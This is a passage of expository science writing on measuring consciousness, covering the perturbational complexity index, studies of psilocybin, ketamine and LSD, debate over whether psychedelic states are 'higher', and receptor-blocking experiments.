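Spontaneous activity can be varied because brain regions are influencing one another in many different ways, or simply because they are noisy. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is an attempt to get at the influence directly by disturbing one part of the cortex and measuring what happens elsewhere. Marcello Massimini, Adenauer Casali and their colleagues introduced it in 2013, partly under the influence of integrated information theory. Researchers calculate it in five steps:

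1. They hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and deliver a brief pulse, which sets off electrical activity in the cortex underneath. They repeat this 200 or 300 times, about once every two seconds. Each pulse makes a click, so volunteers wear earphones playing a masking noise to keep the sound from producing a brain response of its own.
2. They record the EEG from about 60 electrodes and average it over all the pulses. Activity that has nothing to do with the pulse mostly cancels out.
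3. They use a model of the head to estimate where on the cortex the response came from. For each place and each moment between 8 and 300 thousandths of a second after the pulse, they write 1 if the activity is well above its level before the pulse and 0 if it is not. The result is a table with one row for each place and one column for each moment.
4. They apply the Lempel-Ziv algorithm to the table and count the pieces.
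5. They divide the count by the number of pieces expected from a random table with the same size and the same share of 1s.

If *L* is the number of entries in the table and *c* is the count, the index is

PCI = *c* × log<sub>2</sub>(*L*) / (*L* × *H*)

This is the adjustment for length from the 16-digit example with one extra term, *H*, which depends on the share of 1s, *p*:

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

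*H* is 1 if half the entries are 1s, and about 0.47 if a tenth are. A table that is mostly 0s is easy to compress, so without *H* a weak response would score low just for being weak. The index becomes unstable if there is hardly any response, so researchers reject recordings in which *H* is below 0.08, its value when about 1% of the entries are 1s.

A response scores low if it stays near the coil and quickly dies away, because it fills only a few rows of the table. It also scores low if it sweeps across the cortex as one uniform wave, because the rows are nearly identical. To score high, a response must spread widely but take a different course in different places. Researchers describe this as a combination of integration (the parts affect one another) and differentiation (the parts do not all do the same thing).

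Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, measured an average PCI of 0.53 in ten waking volunteers. Earlier studies they review found similarly high scores in dreaming sleep and in people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but paralysed. Scores are low in deep sleep, in coma and under most anaesthetics. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, give 0.31 as the benchmark for consciousness. Researchers compare this benchmark with a person's highest score across several stimulation sessions.

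The best test of PCI involves people who do not respond but may still be having experiences. Breyton and colleagues used recordings of 15 healthy people under anaesthesia, five each on propofol, xenon and ketamine. On waking, the people given propofol or xenon remembered no experience, and their scores under anaesthesia had been below 0.31. The people given ketamine had been just as unresponsive, but they reported dreams, and their scores had stayed in the waking range. In *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026) also found that PCI separated people who reported an experience from people who did not without error, apparently in the same 15 people.

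That is impressive, but the sample is small, and everyone who reported an experience under anaesthesia had received the same drug. Researchers also have to rely on what people remember. As Farnes and colleagues acknowledge, some people report dreams after deep sleep or general anaesthesia, so the benchmark's "unconscious" cases may include some in which people were having experiences.

### Stimulating the brain on psilocybin

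Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, measured PCI in people who had taken psilocybin, a classic psychedelic. The researchers, who included Giulio Tononi, the developer of integrated information theory, ran the study at the Psychiatric University Hospital in Zurich. They recruited 25 healthy people in their twenties and analysed 22, excluding three whose brains responded too weakly to the magnetic pulses. Each volunteer took psilocybin on one day and a placebo on another, two weeks apart, in a double-blind design. Those analysed received 15 or 20 milligrams, depending on body weight.

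An hour after the capsule, the team recorded five minutes of spontaneous EEG with the eyes open and five minutes with them closed. They then stimulated three areas in the right half of the brain with 200 pulses each. From front to back, these were the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement, the primary motor cortex, which controls it, and the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Volunteers watched slow-moving nature scenes during stimulation. They filled in the Altered States of Consciousness scale after the drug had worn off.

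The drug clearly worked. Scores rose on ten of the eleven subscales, and only anxiety did not change reliably. The complexity measures gave the following results:

| Measure | Eyes | Psilocybin compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity | Open | No reliable change |
| Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity | Closed | Higher |
| PCI at each of the three sites | Open | No reliable change |

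When people closed their eyes, their spontaneous activity became less diverse on placebo but not on psilocybin, which accounts for the difference between the two in the closed-eye recordings.

PCI was slightly higher on psilocybin, but the difference was well within what chance would produce and did not vary between the three sites. The team also found no change in how fast complexity built up after the pulse, or in a newer version of the index that is calculated without locating activity on the cortex.

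Psilocybin did change the brain's response to stimulation, even though its complexity, as measured by PCI, stayed about the same. When the researchers stimulated the motor cortex, the response contained more activity at 10 to 25 cycles per second on the drug.

Neither complexity measure had a correlation as strong as 0.5, in either direction, with any of the eleven subscales of experience. Changes in spontaneous diversity were unrelated to the visual effects, though one might expect those to matter most with the eyes closed. The study's strongest correlation, −0.92, was between bliss and the change in size of the premotor cortex's 10-to-25-cycle response. People in whom the response grew less, or shrank, reported more bliss. However, the team chose that frequency range after seeing where psilocybin had changed the response, and compared many brain measures with eleven subscales, so the correlation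 would probably be smaller in a new sample.

The paper mainly concludes that psilocybin makes spontaneous activity more diverse but does not change PCI. The evidence for this contrast is incomplete because the researchers stimulated the brain only while people had their eyes open, and the main measure of spontaneous diversity did not rise with eyes open either. A few electrodes did show higher diversity with eyes open when the team scored each one separately, but most of the contrast is between closed-eye rest and open-eye stimulation. PCI might also have risen if the volunteers had closed their eyes, when the drug's visual effects tend to be strongest. Earlier work found that closing the eyes does not affect PCI in sober people, but this may not hold on psilocybin.

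Whether a study finds "no reliable change" also depends on its sample size. With 22 people, a comparison like this would be more likely to miss a true change of 0.4 standard deviations than to detect it.

### The same result with ketamine

The earlier ketamine study by Farnes and colleagues fills part of this gap. The researchers expected PCI to rise in the psychedelic state because it usually rises and falls with the diversity of spontaneous activity. They studied ten healthy volunteers in Oslo, out of 34 recruited. They excluded many of the others because their responses to the pulses were too weak or noisy.

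An anaesthetist increased the ketamine infusion every five minutes until the volunteer was certain of an effect, then held it steady. The team stimulated one place in each person's brain, usually in the parietal or premotor cortex, 300 times before the infusion and 300 times during it. The study had no placebo, and everyone knew when the drug was running.

PCI averaged 0.53 before ketamine and 0.55 during it, which is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.07. Losing consciousness under propofol lowers the index from around 0.5 to below 0.31, so any effect of ketamine at this dose was small by comparison. Three measures of the diversity of spontaneous activity rose, whether the eyes were open or closed. The contrast between spontaneous and evoked complexity is therefore clearer for ketamine than for psilocybin, although the ketamine result comes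 from only ten people.

The rise in spontaneous diversity was reliable but tiny. Ketamine increased the Lempel-Ziv score by 0.01, while opening the eyes increased it by 0.02. Opening the eyes does not make anyone more or less conscious, yet it had a larger effect than a drug that gave people hallucinations and a sense of leaving their bodies.

Farnes and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in diversity correlated with people's ratings of their altered state, but of the many correlations they calculated, only the one between Lempel-Ziv complexity and anxiety (0.72) was statistically reliable. The correlations with visual imagery were negative, at −0.59 for complex images and −0.53 for simple ones, so if anything, the people who saw more with their eyes closed had smaller increases in diversity. With only ten people, these correlations are weak evidence either way, but they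 do not support the idea that diversity measures the richness of experience.

### Noise, or a weaker alpha rhythm

Both teams think the drugs make spontaneous activity noisier without damaging the network of influences between brain regions. Farnes and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an independent source of noise drives each neuron. Spontaneous activity would then be as diverse as possible, but the neurons would not affect one another, and such a brain would probably not be conscious. PCI would not rise with this kind of noise, because averaging the response over hundreds of pulses removes it. Ort and colleagues suggest that regions which normally share an input become more independent on the drug. This resembles the desynchronisation that Siegel and colleagues found with functional MRI.

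Diverse spontaneous activity does not guarantee a complex response to stimulation, as a computer model shows. Breyton and colleagues simulated 84 connected brain regions and varied how strongly they influenced one another. A simulated pulse produced a complex response only in a narrow middle range of coupling. Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity jumped as coupling entered this range, and stayed high even when coupling became too strong for a complex response. The model does not fit the psychedelic result exactly, because its spontaneous diversity rose with stronger coupling, whereas Ort and colleagues propose greater independence.

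The extra activity is also not necessarily noise. Averaging removes everything that is not tied to the pulse, including orderly activity such as a memory or a sequence of images behind closed eyelids, so an unchanged PCI is equally compatible with more structured activity and more random activity. The functional MRI results of Stoliker and colleagues suggest more structure, at least on the slower timescale of blood flow. Psilocybin made brain activity during rest, music and film easier to tell apart, whereas added randomness alone should have made it harder. Farnes and colleagues also raise the possibility that ketamine increases differentiation and reduces integration, and that the two changes cancel out in the PCI. Other studies have found that ketamine weakens the influence between frontal and parietal areas.

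A less exciting explanation is that spontaneous diversity rises mainly because the alpha rhythm weakens. Alpha normally becomes strong and regular when people close their eyes, which makes the recording more repetitive and lowers its Lempel-Ziv score. Psilocybin weakens alpha, so the score does not fall. This would explain why Ort and colleagues found an effect only with the eyes closed. People whose alpha weakened more had larger increases in diversity, on placebo as well as on psilocybin. When the team corrected the scores using phase-scrambled copies of the recordings, as Schartner and colleagues had done, the link with alpha disappeared and the drug's effect remained at only a few scattered electrodes.

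Schartner and colleagues found that more of the effect remained after the same kind of correction, especially for LSD and ketamine. This may be partly because their volunteers had their eyes open, when alpha is weaker. For psilocybin, the two studies differ less than they seem to, because the increase that remained in the MEG recordings was not statistically reliable.

*LSD reconfigures cortical dynamics through faster brain rhythms and increased fractal dimension* (Subramani, Nest and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that LSD does more than weaken these rhythms. The researchers reanalysed closed-eye MEG recordings of 17 people from the Imperial College LSD study, with and without music. Most earlier studies measured the strength of alpha as the total activity in a fixed frequency band, which is misleading if the rhythm speeds up. Some of the rhythm may move out of the band. All brain recordings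 also contain background activity that weakens at higher frequencies, so a faster rhythm sits on a lower background and can look weaker than it is.

The researchers therefore separated the rhythms from the background and located the peak of each rhythm in 360 regions of the cortex. On LSD, the alpha peak moved up by about 2 cycles per second on average, and the beta peak by about 5. Both rhythms also weakened, even after the researchers allowed for the shift. Alpha weakened most in the temporal lobes, and beta weakened across much of the cortex. Calculations that ignored the shift made the weakening look more widespread than it was. The uncorrected results showed a prominent effect in the posterior cingulate, a default mode hub, but it disappeared when the researchers removed the background.

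A 2025 preprint, *LSD reconfigures the frequency-specific network landscape of the human brain*, reports that activity at 12.1 and 13.3 cycles per second became more prominent in 14 people on LSD. This would be hard to reconcile with a weaker alpha rhythm unless the rhythm had also shifted to a higher frequency.

Subramani and colleagues also found that LSD raised Lempel-Ziv complexity across the cortex, with the largest increase towards the back, and that background activity fell off less steeply with frequency. These changes are probably connected, because a recording with relatively more fast activity crosses its average more often, which produces shorter and more varied runs of 0s and 1s. The researchers adjusted their scores for length, with the same formula as in the 16-digit example, but this does not correct for the mix of frequencies. At least part of the rise in complexity may therefore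 be the change in frequencies measured in another way.

The researchers had expected music to strengthen the effects of LSD on the brain, since it is known to intensify the experience and to increase emotion and imagery. Instead, the effects tended to be slightly weaker with music, much as a simple task had weakened the effect of psilocybin in Siegel and colleagues' scans. This is a problem for the claim that more diverse brain activity means richer experience.

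*Psychedelics Distinctly Alter Brain Entropy and Complexity Compared to Psychostimulants* (Larsen, McCulloch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two classes of drug and, as its title indicates, concluded that their effects differ. This makes general arousal a less likely cause of the greater diversity seen on psychedelics. But it does not show that diversity is a correlate of the psychedelic experience, because the alpha rhythm and the mix of frequencies could also change differently on a psychedelic and a stimulant.

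If weaker alpha is behind most of the increase, the finding is still useful. Researchers associate strong alpha with the suppression of visual input, so losing it might help people see patterns with their eyes closed. But alpha would then be a better candidate for a content NCC than the increase itself, and a limited one, since it also weakens whenever a sober person opens their eyes. PCI, by contrast, does not track what people experience on psilocybin or ketamine, and it stays in the waking range during vivid experiences of very different kinds, as we would expect of a measure that tracked the presence of experience but not its contents.

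## Whether the psychedelic state is a higher level of consciousness

Psychedelics do not produce a higher level of consciousness in any useful sense, because they seem to enhance some of the capacities that go with being conscious and impair others. Popular and academic writers have often called the psychedelic state a higher one. The idea made headlines in April 2017, when Schartner and colleagues published their finding that signal diversity can rise above its ordinary waking level. The University of Sussex titled its press release *First evidence for higher state of consciousness found* (2017), and newspapers repeated the phrase, as in The Irish News' *Scientists have found evidence of a higher state of consciousness* (2017).

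The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who worked on the study, was more careful in the release. He described the psychedelic state as a higher level "only with respect to this specific mathematical measure", and the team stressed that higher did not mean better. Seth, Schartner and four colleagues later complained in Scientific American's *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness* that a headline in The Independent had played on the scientific and cultural meanings of "higher". Their complaint is fair, although the university's own title had the same ambiguity.

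Signal diversity falls in deep sleep and under some anaesthetics, so researchers use it as an index of how conscious someone is. Headline writers assumed that the index means the same thing above the waking level as below it. Schartner and colleagues came close to assuming this too when they wrote that the one-dimensional scale extends in both directions from ordinary waking. But an index can work in one range and fail in another. Body temperature, for example, helps to tell a living person from a corpse, but a fever does not make anyone more alive. Two findings also give specific reasons to doubt signal diversity here. In the ketamine study by Farnes and colleagues, opening the eyes raised it twice as much as the drug did, and PCI, the other main index of level, did not measurably rise on ketamine or psilocybin.

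### Levels, and the two-axis picture

The idea of levels of consciousness fits best in the clinic, where doctors rank patients with severe brain injuries from the vegetative state, through the minimally conscious state, to emergence from that state. Minimally conscious patients show some signs of awareness. Clinical neuropsychology has traditionally placed every overall state of consciousness, including sleep and anaesthesia, on one such scale.

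Dreams fit this scale badly, so many researchers use the two axes of wakefulness and awareness instead. A person in a coma is low on both. Roseman and colleagues considered the psychedelic state an anomaly on these axes too, and suggested that consciousness is broader when the brain can enter more states and move between them more easily. But the awareness axis still only measures more or less awareness, and it has no obvious place for someone who sees elaborate scenes behind closed eyes and cannot follow a conversation.

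In 2016, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued against ranking overall states of consciousness by level. *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states* (Fortier-Davy and Millière, 2020) describes a conceptual and an empirical argument against levels. The conceptual argument is that being conscious may not come in degrees, just as a fast, furry dog is no more a dog than a slow, bald one. The empirical argument is that overall states differ in several respects at once, so they cannot easily be put in order.

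### What psychedelics enhance and impair

In *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, Bayne and Carter (2018) applied the empirical argument to LSD and psilocybin. They used only laboratory findings from peer-reviewed journals and gave priority to the most common and reliable effects. Olivia Carter, a neuroscientist, had run several of the relevant experiments.

| Aspect of consciousness | Change on LSD or psilocybin |
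|---|---|
| Sensory perception | More vivid, with a wider "bandwidth" |
| Thinking | Worse attention, memory, decision-making and abstract thought |
| Unity, self, space and time | Altered, with no clear direction |

Problems with abstract thought, such as trouble understanding proverbs, count against a higher level only if consciousness involves more than having experiences. Bayne and his colleagues think a person's overall way of being conscious depends partly on which contents the person can experience and partly on how far the person can use them to think and act. Someone who judges the level only by how much a person experiences could accept every impairment in the table and still call the state higher.

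The evidence that perception becomes more vivid comes from volunteers' answers to questionnaires, whereas researchers have measured the losses with tests. Carter and others reported in 2004 that psilocybin impaired high-level but not low-level motion perception, so more vivid perception need not be more accurate.

### Tracking moving dots

One test shows that what people on psilocybin report can differ greatly from how they perform. They often believe that they can monitor more things at once, which is partly why Carter, Burr and colleagues tested this ability in *Using Psilocybin to Investigate the Relationship between Attention, Working Memory* (2005). Eight volunteers saw 20 dots on a screen, and between two and eight of the dots briefly changed colour to mark them as targets. All the dots then looked the same and moved at random for three seconds. When they stopped, four turned orange,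 and the volunteer had to pick the one that had been a target.

The researchers assumed that a person tracks a certain number of targets perfectly and guesses among the four orange dots if the relevant target is not one of them. If there are *T* targets and the person can track *N* of them, the expected share of correct answers, when *N* is smaller than *T*, is

*p* = *N*/*T* + (*T* − *N*)/(4*T*)

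Two hours after a dose of 215 micrograms per kilogram of body weight (about 15 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person), volunteers tracked an average of 2.24 dots, compared with 3.15 on placebo. By the formula, with five targets, these averages correspond to about 59% correct answers on the drug and 72% on placebo. The volunteers did worse at something that people on the drug feel they do better.

### Memory, control and speed

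The same eight people also watched boxes light up on a screen and then touched them in the same order. Psilocybin did not reliably change how long a sequence they could remember. But eight people are too few to rule out an effect, and in another experiment from the same laboratory, 12 volunteers remembered shorter sequences at a higher dose.

*Acute effects of psilocybin on attention and executive functioning in healthy volunteers* (Yousefi, Lietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 studies and pooled their results. Psilocybin slowed responses by 1.13 standard deviations, a large effect, and higher doses slowed them more. The review may have missed unpublished studies with weaker results, but the slowing remained after a correction for this.

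Psilocybin probably causes a moderate loss of accuracy. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that it has no effect, but they estimate a fall of 0.45 standard deviations, with a likely range from a fall of 0.93 to a rise of 0.03. The effect also depends on the task. When 20 volunteers took a timed test of matching symbols to digits, they attempted far fewer matches on the highest dose (30 milligrams per 70 kilograms) but made no more mistakes. When 16 volunteers had to name the ink colour of words that spelled colours, a common test of mental control, they were slower and less accurate.

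Each of these tests measures more than one ability. A person may answer slowly because their hands are slow, they are concentrating poorly, or they find the drug's visual effects more interesting than the task. Still, the results show little sign of improvement, apart from small gains in accuracy on some attention tests at very low doses.

### Binocular rivalry

Two experiments used the contrast described at the start, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's experience alternates between them. In *Modulating the rate and rhythmicity of perceptual rivalry alternations* (2005), 12 volunteers took a placebo and two doses of psilocybin, 115 and 250 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Ninety minutes after either dose, their experience switched more slowly and less regularly. The switching then sped up again, and in some people became much faster than before the drug.

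In *Psilocybin links binocular rivalry switch rate to attention and subjective arousal levels*, Carter, Hasler and colleagues (2007) found the same slowing in ten volunteers, who also spent more of the time seeing a mixture of the two pictures. It is hard to say whether these changes make someone more or less conscious, because seeing both pictures at once arguably means experiencing more, but slower switching arguably means experiencing less variety.

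### Judging time

Volunteers often report that time slows down, speeds up or stops on psychedelics. Wittmann, Carter and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of psilocybin on time perception and temporal control of behaviour*, asked people to reproduce the length of a sound and to tap along with a beat. On psilocybin, people made their reproductions too short when the sound lasted longer than about three seconds, and had trouble keeping time with beats more than two seconds apart. They performed normally at shorter intervals. When they tapped at their own pace, they slowed from a tap every 0.69 seconds to one every 0.95 seconds.

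Because performance worsened only on longer intervals, Wittmann and colleagues suspect that the drug interferes with the attention and memory needed to keep track of them. *Effects of varied doses of psilocybin on time interval reproduction* (Wackermann, Wittmann and colleagues, 2008) reached a similar conclusion using a model named after the water clock. The model treats time as filling a leaky vessel, which loses more the longer someone has to hold an interval in mind. Psilocybin increased the estimated leak 90 minutes after the dose.

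LSD can change time judgements without a psychedelic experience. Older volunteers given ten micrograms, too little to noticeably alter consciousness, reproduced intervals of two seconds or more as longer than on placebo, whereas people on psilocybin reproduced them as shorter. A change in time judgement is therefore a poor sign of how altered a person's consciousness is.

### Gains and losses with different causes

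The tracking and rivalry experiments also included ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. Volunteers who took it before psilocybin had few of the visual effects and little loss of boundaries, but they still tracked only 2.35 dots, their rivalry was as slow as with psilocybin alone, and they felt less alert. If psilocybin changed consciousness by moving it along a single scale, blocking this receptor should have reduced all these effects.

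This is good evidence that they are separate, though it comes from groups of eight and ten people. It does not separate perception neatly from thinking, because ketanserin did weaken the drug's effect on the ink-colour test. In another experiment, blocking serotonin-2 receptors, but not dopamine receptors, prevented the slowing on a memory task.

### Whether the dimensions add up

Bayne and Carter conclude that conscious states differ along several dimensions and that calling the psychedelic state higher is inappropriate. Farrow (2018), in *Altered consciousness isn't higher consciousness*, an account of Bayne's views, argues that it makes no sense to say the gains and losses cancel out and leave the state somewhere in the middle, because some experiences, such as a feeling of oneness, differ in kind. Some readers were angry because they took Bayne and Carter's paper to mean that the psychedelic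 state is lower. Carter told the neuroscientist Katrin Preller, in *The Dimensions of Consciousness* (2020), that this was not the intention, and that asking whether the state is higher is the wrong question.

Fortier-Davy and Millière agree with the multidimensional approach, but they see a gap in the argument. It assumes that the psychedelic state would be higher if it scored higher on every dimension. That would not follow if the dimensions have nothing in common. A person who is richer and taller and has higher blood pressure than another is not higher overall in any sense. But if the dimensions can be compared, we could weigh a large gain on one against a small loss on another, and so speak of degrees of consciousness again, just as we might say that someone's well-being is better overall despite a slight loss of meaning in their life.

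On a middle view, ordinary waking could be higher than deep sleep because it is higher on every dimension, while waking and the psychedelic state cannot be ranked. This ranking wouldn't require anyone to say how much one dimension counts against another. It would keep the ordering that doctors need for most patients and still reject headlines that call the psychedelic state higher. Carter now doubts that any state would be higher than waking on every dimension, because concentration seems to compete with rich sensation, as when people turn the music down to work.

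Fortier-Davy and Millière also doubt that there is a single psychedelic state to rank. At low doses of LSD the world may merely feel strange, at medium doses objects seem to change shape, and at high doses people may see things that are not there. Low doses can increase thoughts about oneself, while higher doses can stop them. Very high doses may even narrow perception. Fortier-Davy and Millière quote an anonymous report from someone who took about 500 micrograms of LSD and could "barely see anything". This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a higher dose may not always produce more experience.

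Others defend the single scale because it is useful. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* (2019) accepts that consciousness has several aspects, but argues that science benefits from simple guiding principles and that the proposed dimensions are still vague. The dimensions are indeed vague. Bayne and Carter's three groups are convenient headings, and Fortier-Davy and Millière ask whether to add others, such as how real an experience feels. But a single scale can be useful for ranking unresponsive patients without extending above waking.

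Seth, Schartner and colleagues defend the more modest idea that greater signal diversity reflects a larger repertoire of brain states, which could plausibly underlie particular features of the psychedelic experience, such as the blending of the senses, vivid imagination and ego dissolution. Poor performance on attention tests does not refute this idea, because it concerns the richness of experience. However, people whose signal diversity rises more do not consistently report more visual effects, which weakens the idea. Richness may also have several components, since losing the sense of self could remove one part of experience while the imagery expands another.

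### What this means for the search

If psychedelics do not raise a single quantity called the level of consciousness, no brain measure can be the correlate of such a rise, however closely it follows the dose. Researchers would have to look for correlates of particular changes instead. They could score the same people on vividness, tracking and time judgement during a scan or recording, and look for brain measures that follow one score but not the others. Most studies so far have compared brain activity only with questionnaires.

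The argument still allows for a single measure of whether a person is conscious at all, which PCI may provide. It also allows for one change in the brain causing several of the effects. Carter and colleagues suspect that people on psilocybin track fewer dots because they cannot ignore the distracting ones. If the brain suppressed less of its input, perception might become richer and attention worse, so one neural change would raise one dimension and lower the other.

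## Blocking the receptor, and giving psychedelics to unconscious brains

Blocking the serotonin 2A receptor prevents almost all of the experience that LSD and psilocybin cause, so it depends on this receptor. Nobody yet knows whether activating the receptor could restore experience to a brain that has lost it. Only one published case involves a patient with a disorder of consciousness taking a classic psychedelic. Her brain activity became more varied, but she temporarily stopped responding to people.

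Experiments that intervene in this way provide stronger evidence than correlations. If people with a weaker alpha rhythm report more vivid imagery, the weaker rhythm may cause the imagery, the imagery may weaken the rhythm, or a stronger response to the drug may cause both. Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities by changing one factor and observing the effect. Giving someone LSD is an imprecise intervention because the drug acts on several receptors and changes arousal. Adding a blocker is more precise. The same person takes the same dose of LSD with and without the blocker, and if the experience disappears, it must have depended on what the blocker stopped.

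The process the blocker stopped may be only a prerequisite for the experience, as the eyes are for seeing a face, rather than part of the NCC.

### How completely ketanserin blocks the experience

Franz Vollenweider and colleagues in Zurich reported the first experiment of this kind with psilocybin in 1998. Healthy volunteers took 250 micrograms per kilogram, with or without a blocker beforehand. Ketanserin, which mainly blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, weakened the drug's psychosis-like effects, more so at 40 milligrams than at 20. Risperidone, an antipsychotic that blocks the same receptor, also weakened them. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic that mainly blocks dopamine receptors, made them stronger.

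In the same laboratory's later study, *Effective connectivity changes in LSD-induced altered states of consciousness in humans*, 25 volunteers took a placebo, 100 micrograms of LSD, and LSD an hour after 40 milligrams of ketanserin, on separate days. When they took ketanserin first, their scores on the Altered States of Consciousness scale did not differ reliably from their placebo scores. This also counts against the idea that expectation produces most of the experience, since volunteers had little reason to expect a weaker effect on one LSD day than on the other.

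Ketanserin also prevents some of the changes that psychedelics cause in brain recordings. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders*, a review, describes an EEG experiment in which 26 men looked at pictures. Psilocybin weakened their alpha rhythm before each picture appeared and reduced an electrical response that normally occurs about 170 milliseconds afterward. The smaller response was associated with changes in what the men saw, including hallucinations. Ketanserin prevented all of these effects.

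Ketanserin blocks psilocybin's effects on performance less completely. In experiments by Carter and colleagues, it did not restore normal dot tracking or binocular rivalry, perhaps because psilocin also activates other serotonin receptors.

Activating the receptor is not enough to produce a psychedelic experience either. Rodents twitch their heads on psychedelics and can learn to tell DMT from an inactive injection. In experiments reviewed in *Ayahuasca and Its Main Component N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)* (Melani, Papini and colleagues, 2026), a serotonin 2A blocker abolished both responses to DMT. But lisuride, which partly activates the same receptor, is not a psychedelic. The difference may lie inside the neuron, where an activated receptor can set off more than one chain of chemical signals. In mice, the strength of the chain that begins with a protein called Gq predicts how psychedelic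 a drug is. The experience therefore depends on what follows the receptor's activation, and researchers have proposed three main accounts of this.

### The thalamic gate

Mark Geyer and Vollenweider proposed that psychedelics open a filter in the thalamus, through which most signals from the senses reach the cortex. On their account, the striatum normally limits what the thalamus passes on. Too much activation of serotonin 2A receptors weakens the striatum's influence, so the thalamus passes on more signals from the body and the outside world than the cortex can process. This overload causes a flood of sensation, muddled thinking and ego dissolution.

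This account makes predictions about direction. Influence from the thalamus on the cortex should increase, and influence from the striatum on the thalamus should decrease. To test them in the LSD study, Katrin Preller and colleagues used dynamic causal modelling, which treats the activity *x* of each region as changing under the influence of every region in the model:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> + *v*<sub>i</sub>

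Here *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the influence of region *j* on region *i*, and *v*<sub>i</sub> is random fluctuation. Positive influences are excitatory and negative ones inhibitory. The model predicts the blood signal that a given set of influences would produce, and the researchers look for the set that best matches the scans. The four regions they included were the thalamus, the ventral striatum, the posterior cingulate cortex and part of the temporal cortex. The table gives the four results that matter most for the gate.

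| Influence | Change on LSD | Did ketanserin prevent it? | Prediction of the gate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus on posterior cingulate | Stronger | Yes | Stronger |
| Posterior cingulate on thalamus | Weaker | Yes | None |
| Ventral striatum on thalamus | Weaker | No | Weaker, through the 2A receptor |
| Thalamus on temporal cortex | Weaker | No | Stronger |

The thalamus's increased influence on the posterior cingulate under LSD is the best evidence for the gate. At 0.28 hertz, the increase was nearly three times the size the team considers typical, and it disappeared along with the experience when volunteers took ketanserin. But the thalamus had less influence on the temporal cortex, so LSD did not open a general filter. The team concludes that the drug redirects the flow of information instead of flooding the cortex.

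The result for the striatum fits the original account less well. Its influence on the thalamus fell as predicted, but it also fell in volunteers who had taken ketanserin and felt no psychedelic effects. Weaker control by the striatum is therefore not enough to produce the experience. Preller and colleagues suggest that this weaker control may matter only when the 2A receptor is also active, or that a higher dose of LSD might have had noticeable effects despite the blocker. They suspect that dopamine is involved, because LSD also acts on dopamine receptors, which are plentiful in the striatum.

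The study had no session with ketanserin alone, so some of the changes that the blocker seemed to cause or prevent may be its own effects. The team also combined all the volunteers' scans before fitting the model, so it could not check whether people with larger changes had stronger experiences. In the mega-analysis by Girn and colleagues, the dorsal striatum became more coupled to sensory networks, but the evidence for a change in the thalamus was weak. Averaging over many connections could hide increases in some and decreases in others, which is roughly the mix that the LSD model predicts.

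### The claustrum and the deep layers of the cortex

The claustrum is a thin sheet of neurons beneath the insula, with connections to most of the cortex and many serotonin 2A receptors. Crick and Koch suggested in 2005 that it might bind separate features into one experience, as a conductor coordinates an orchestra. More recently, Manoj Doss and colleagues proposed that the frontal cortex activates the claustrum, which then helps distant cortical regions work together as networks. In their account, a psychedelic disturbs the claustrum through its 2A receptors, the networks lose coordination, and the person finds it harder to control their thoughts.

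The main human evidence is a 2020 scanning study by Frederick Barrett and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Psilocybin reduced the size of fluctuations in the claustrum in both hemispheres and changed its coupling with several networks, including the default mode network. These results are correlations, and the claustrum is thinner than the cubes of tissue that most scanners measure, so its signal is hard to separate from that of its neighbours. Testing the account would require blocking the receptor in the claustrum alone, which nobody has done in people.

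The third account starts in the cortex. In *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, Gregory Scott and Robin Carhart-Harris point out that most serotonin 2A receptors sit on large neurons in layer 5, one of the cortex's deep layers. These are the only cortical cells with branches that reach through every layer, so they are well placed to combine signals. If a psychedelic makes them easier to excite, they may fire out of step with one another, weakening the rhythms that depend on their firing together.

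Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues' 2013 MEG recordings of 15 men on psilocybin fit this account. Psilocybin weakened rhythms in association cortex but did not change fast responses to simple pictures and to movements. When the researchers fitted a model of cortical layers to the recordings, the best explanation for the change in the posterior cingulate was that deep-layer neurons had become more excitable. This explanation depends on the model being accurate, since MEG cannot record the layers separately. The receptor also seems to be common in the layers above.

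The LSD study gives mixed support. The posterior cingulate became less inhibited, which suggests that it was easier to excite. But ketanserin prevented the experience without preventing this change, so either the change has little to do with what people feel, or some receptor other than 2A produced it. The three accounts could all be partly right, since the drug reaches the thalamus, the claustrum and the cortex at the same time, and so does a blocker taken by mouth.

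### The proposal to treat disorders of consciousness

All of these studies involve people who stay conscious. Researchers would learn more about the state NCC by giving a psychedelic to an unconscious person and seeing whether experience returns. Scott and Carhart-Harris proposed something close to this in 2019, suggesting that psilocybin be given to patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, for whom no treatment has consistently worked.

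Brain activity is less complex in patients with more severe conditions. It is less complex in vegetative patients, for example, than in minimally conscious ones. Psychedelics make spontaneous brain activity more complex in healthy people. Scott and Carhart-Harris reason from this that psilocybin might do the same in patients, and that their awareness might increase as well. They do not claim that complexity causes awareness, but they say their hypothesis would be wrong if complexity could rise without awareness.

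The argument's weak point is that its two premises rely partly on different measures. Much of the best evidence on patients comes from PCI, which psilocybin did not measurably change in Ort and colleagues' healthy volunteers. The drug instead raises the diversity of spontaneous activity, which may partly be noise. Scott and Carhart-Harris also contrast psilocybin with stimulants, which they think raise arousal more than the content of experience, but according to *Psychedelics for Brain Injury*, nobody had measured complexity in such patients after giving them stimulants.

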